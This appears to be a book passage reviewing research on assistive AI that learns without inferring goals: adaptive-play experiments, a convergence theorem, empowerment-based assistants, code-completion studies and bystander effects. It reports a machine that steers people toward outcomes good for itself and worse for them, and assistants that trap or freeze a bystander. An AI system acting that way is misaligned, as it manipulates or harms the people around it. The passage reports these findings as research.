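1. The machine plays the rule with slope *L*. The human adjusts *h* until she can't lower the cost any further, and the machine records where she settles, *h*′.
2. The machine plays the rule again with slope *L* + Δ and records where its own action settles, *m*″.
3. The new human estimate is *h*′. The new machine estimate is *m̂* + α · (*m*″ − *m̂*), where α sets how far it moves towards *m*″.

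Isa and colleagues used *L* = 0, Δ = 1 and α = 1, so the machine stays at *m̂* in the first trial. The human can change only the ½*h*² part of the cost, so she settles at 0, and the human estimate is correct after one round.

In the second trial, the machine moves one unit for every unit the human moves, so *m* = *h* − *ĥ* + *m̂*. The human now faces the cost ½*h*² + ½(*h* − *ĥ* + *m̂*)², which is lowest at *h* = (*ĥ* − *m̂*)/2. This puts the machine at

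*m*″ = (*m̂* − *ĥ*)/2

With α = 1, that becomes the new machine estimate. The table starts from the estimates *ĥ* = 0 and *m̂* = 0.65.

| Round | Where the human settles in the second trial | New machine estimate | Cost at the new estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.65 | 0.211 |
| 1 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0.053 |
| 2 | −0.1625 | 0.1625 | 0.013 |
| 3 | −0.081 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 10 | −0.0006 | 0.0006 | below 0.000001 |

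A wrong human estimate can temporarily make a correct machine estimate wrong. Starting from *ĥ* = 0.65 and *m̂* = 0, the machine estimate moves to −0.325 in the first round because the second trial still uses the old *ĥ*. Even so, from any starting point, the total cost at least halves in the first round and then falls by three quarters in each later round.

### Why the human does the work

The human has no way to show that the machine's position is bad if the machine stays still, but she controls both positions once its action depends on hers. At *m̂* = 0.65, she moves from her own best position to −0.325 because this also brings the machine down to 0.325 and halves the total cost. The machine only has to stay there, without inferring why she moved.

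On a graph with *h* on one axis and *m* on the other, each rule is a straight line through the current estimate, and the human finds the point with the lowest cost on that line. A single line isn't enough. If the machine always used slope 1 and took both new estimates from where the pair settled, it would draw the same line every time and stop at (−0.325, 0.325). Alternating between slopes 1 and 0 gives the human a new line to search on each trial, and the cost halves each time.

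Kleine Büning and colleagues' assistant also commits first, but it uses the partner's response to rule out reward functions that don't fit. Isa and colleagues' machine keeps no list of possible goals, so it needs no Boltzmann formula or other leader model for Bayes' rule. But it learns only one point. It would behave identically if every cost were ten times as high, and it doesn't learn how much worse a nearby action would be. If the walker came to a hill that changed the best combination, a machine that knew her cost function might recalculate, while this one would have to start another series of trials.

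The speed also depends on how much the human cares about the machine's action. Suppose *m* matters only a ninth as much as *h*, so the cost is ½*h*² + ¹⁄₁₈*m*². With slope 1, she corrects the machine only slightly, so each round leaves 90% of the error, and 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds. A slope of 3 would restore the halving, because the machine would then move three times as far as the human does. But a machine that doesn't know the cost can't calculate which slope to use.

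### Keeping a circle small

Isa and colleagues tested the scalar game on 80 people recruited online, ten for each of eight starting estimates. Participants moved a mouse from side to side to set *h*. A black circle grew and shrank with the cost, and they were told to "keep this circle as small as possible". Each person played ten rounds of two ten-second trials, and the machine used the average actions over the last five seconds of each trial. To stop people from memorising the answer, the program put the best position away from the centre of the screen and reversed the mouse direction at random between trials.

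The machine's estimates moved quickly towards the best pair from all eight starting points, and their path closely matched a simulation in which the human always responds perfectly. In three larger games, the human, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. These games, with 20 new participants each, gave the same general result.

| Numbers controlled by human and machine | Trials per round | Seconds per trial | Ten rounds take |
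|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 min 20 s |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 min |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 25 | 12 min 30 s |
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 25 | 20 min 50 s |

Trials were longer when people had to steer in two directions, because they found this harder. The number of trials also grows, since the machine needs one for each pairing of a human number with a machine number, plus one with the original slopes. With ten numbers each, a single round would take 101 trials, or 42 minutes at 25 seconds each.

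The larger versions also add up the changes from the extra trials. If the human controls four numbers and α is still 1, the formulas predict that the machine will overshoot so far that its error changes sign every round without shrinking, so a designer would have to choose a smaller α.

### A guarantee for other costs and other learners

Isa, Burden and Ratliff prove in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (2026) that a later version of the algorithm converges for a much wider class of costs. In each round, the helper now picks one rule at random from a set instead of running the full set of trials. Its partner adapts for a limited number of steps, and the point they reach together becomes the next estimate.

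In a poster on this work, Isa lists three assumptions. The first is that the cost is smooth, so its slope doesn't change abruptly. The second is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that

½ · (steepness of the cost)² ≥ μ · (cost − lowest possible cost)

for some positive number μ. It rules out flat places where the partner could get stuck before reaching the lowest cost. The quadratic cost above meets it with μ = 1. The third assumption, "subspace alignment", concerns the helper's rules. In effect, the lines they create must lead downhill often enough.

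If the partner responds without random error, the expected excess cost after *k* epochs is at most

ρ^*k* · (initial excess cost)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the limit falls to a thousandth of the initial excess after ten epochs. If the partner's adaptation is noisy, the limit has a constant added to it, called the *noise floor*. The guarantee then brings the pair close to the best result, but further epochs don't reduce what remains.

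The helper's designer can influence the floor. According to Isa, a weak response by the helper slows progress, while a strong one amplifies noise. Longer epochs give the partner more time to adapt but can add noise. The scalar game shows the first trade-off. The last column below assumes that the human misses her best position at random in each trial, typically by 0.05.

| Slope in the second trial | Machine's error left after each round, without noise | Typical lasting error with noise |
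|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.15 |

A helper could therefore start with a steep slope and reduce it as the pair gets closer.

The 2026 paper also replaces the human with a reinforcement-learning agent in the cart-pole task, a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The agent learned from the cost, and the helper saw only the agent's actions. Isa and colleagues report consistent convergence there too. This is evidence that the partner doesn't have to respond like a person using a mouse, but a learning agent is also a favourable partner because it acts only to lower the cost.

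### What the circle made easy

In the mouse experiments, the researchers set the participants' goal by choosing a cost. They displayed it continuously, so participants could see at once whether a movement had helped. Isa and colleagues call the prescribed cost a key limitation, though it also let them check the machine's answer against the true one. Someone wearing an exoskeleton has no such display of their energy use, and may also care about comfort or balance.

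Participants also had to adapt quickly. Before, during and after the experiment, they had up to five attempts to hold the mouse near the best position, and those who failed had to leave. The results therefore describe people who can find a minimum within one trial. If a walker needed five minutes to get used to each new rule, ten rounds of the simplest game would take 100 minutes.

The tested cost was unusually simple, because the human's best position was 0 whatever the machine did. Isa and colleagues say that pilot tests with other quadratic costs also converged, but they don't report the data. The 2026 theorem covers more complicated costs, as long as they don't change.

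### If the goal moves

A change in the human's goal between rounds does limited damage because the machine, unlike the follower that was 99.9% sure of red, has no belief about the goal to revise. Suppose the estimates are correct at (0, 0) and the human's best position then jumps to 0.4, while the machine's stays at 0. After the next round the estimates are (0.4, 0.2), and the remaining error halves each round after that.

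A jump between the two trials of a round is worse. The first trial has already recorded the old human position, 0. In the second, the human drags the machine to 0.2 while trying to reach her new target. The estimates become (0, 0.2), so the human estimate is out of date and the machine has moved away from a correct position. One round later the estimates are (0.4, 0.3), and the machine's error starts to halve only from that point.

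If the goal drifts slowly, the machine's estimate of its best action lags behind. When the best action moves by 0.05 per round, the estimate settles at about 0.1 behind at the start of each round. If the goal jumps every round or two, the machine is always adjusting to a previous goal. Neither paper tests a moving goal, and a machine that observes only actions can't easily distinguish a new goal from a careless movement.

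### The same method can serve the machine

The experiments rely on earlier evidence that people respond well to a machine's rule even when nobody explains it. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), the human and the machine had different costs. Participants saw only their own cost, shown as a bar they had to keep short. In three experiments with 20 people each, their actions were close to the best responses that theory predicted.

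In the third experiment, the machine also varied the slope of its rule between trials. It measured its own cost under each slope and changed the slope to lower that cost, instead of staying where the human led it. Over ten rounds, it steered people to the outcome that was best for itself and worse for them, even though each person still responded sensibly to the bar on the screen.

A person who sees only her own cost may find it hard to tell this machine from a helpful one. Both set their actions by a rule based on hers and change that rule after observing her. In Isa and colleagues' game, she is protected because the machine has no cost of its own to lower. She could lose that protection with an exoskeleton that also minimizes its battery use.

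### Helping with whatever she might want

An assistant can also avoid inferring a person's goal by making many goals easier to reach. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed training assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens later. An assistant that moves a box out of a doorway helps her if she wants to go through the doorway and usually does no harm if she doesn't.

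*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called *effective empowerment*. It is the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, added up over time with less weight on the distant future. Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one thing by observing another. Suppose the person turns left half the time and right half the time. If a box blocks the right-hand door and she ends up in the left-hand room either way, knowing her choice doesn't help predict where she will be, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant moves the box, each turn leads to a different room and her empowerment is 1 bit.

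"Effective" means that the calculation uses what she tends to do. If she turns left 90% of the time, the open doors give her only 0.47 bits, and none if she always turns left. The measure therefore gives more weight to options she uses than to options she merely has, but it assigns little value to helping someone whose next action is already certain.

Directly computing how much the human's actions affect later states is impractical in a large environment. Myers and colleagues instead train one network to predict later states from the current state and both players' actions, and another to predict them without the human's action. The assistant is rewarded according to how much knowing her action improves the prediction. If knowing it doubles the predicted probability of the state that later occurs, the reward is 1 bit. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to act so that her choices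 have a greater effect on later states.

The link to her real goals is a theorem. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, goals spread evenly over all possible states, and an environment in which every state is reachable. If the assistant also looks far enough ahead, then

average reward ≥ (*e*/β) · √(effective empowerment)

Quadrupling her empowerment thus doubles a lower bound on her reward, averaged over all the goals she might have. The bound may not hold for her actual goal, and real goals are far from evenly distributed.

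Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players played the human's role.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

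The new assistant had the highest score in all three kitchens. The reward-inference method was a weak baseline, no better than random movement in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The table shows that empowerment can work where one attempt at inference failed, but not that it would beat a good goal-inferring assistant such as AssistanceZero. Myers and colleagues did not test the new assistant with real people.

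This approach copes with changing goals better than the others because the assistant never relied on the old goal and so has nothing to correct. But it can help only where useful actions don't depend much on the goal. In ColorGrid, the follower helps by taking the right colour, and it can't learn which colour that is by giving the leader more options.

Myers and colleagues raise the main objection to their own approach, which is that pursuing a goal often means giving up options. A couple who have a child have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. In the kitchen, a cook who adds the last ingredient can no longer make the other dishes. An assistant that maximized only her future influence might score higher if she never finished.

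### Stopping where the choices begin

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapt the idea to programs that suggest code as someone types. Their assistant completes the predictable parts and stops when the programmer has a real choice to make. To create training examples, they cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of text that follows. They keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above 2^(−η), where they choose η.

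Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.54. With η = 0.32 the cut-off is 0.80, so the example ends after the third piece. With η = 4 the cut-off is 0.06, so the example continues past the fourth.

Predictability is only a rough guide to empowerment. A programmer can't exert much influence by typing what anyone would have typed, but an unpredictable choice may not matter either. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and have no effect on what the program does. The method also doesn't avoid inference entirely, because predicting a programmer's next line often means guessing what she is trying to write.

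When a language model played the programmer, the success rate on competition problems was, on average, nearly three times as high with the trained assistants as with assistants trained on continuations chosen without this rule. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people use both a trained assistant and the same language model without the training, which was limited to short suggestions. The participants did not know which assistant was which.

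| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. These figures imply that they accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with 21 from the other, so most preferred the assistant that contributed less. In Minecraft, a model that predicted the builder's next action hardly helped, but here finishing a predictable line saves typing, and stopping early saves the programmer from reading and deleting a wrong guess. The study can't separate the effect of where the assistant stopped from the effect of fewer and shorter interruptions on this preference, and it used only two programming problems.

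### Whose options count

An assistant that gives one person more control can leave someone nearby with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve her goal. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

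| What the assistant can do | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him did nothing for the user. The largest difference appeared when the assistant could freeze him. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze him to keep him out of the user's way. The empowerment calculation modelled the bystander as moving at random, so freezing him had less value. The user and the bystander were route-planning programs that never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. The percentages don't show how much control the bystander lost.

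Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The sum gave both people equal weight, but they say there is no single correct way to decide whom an assistant should favour.
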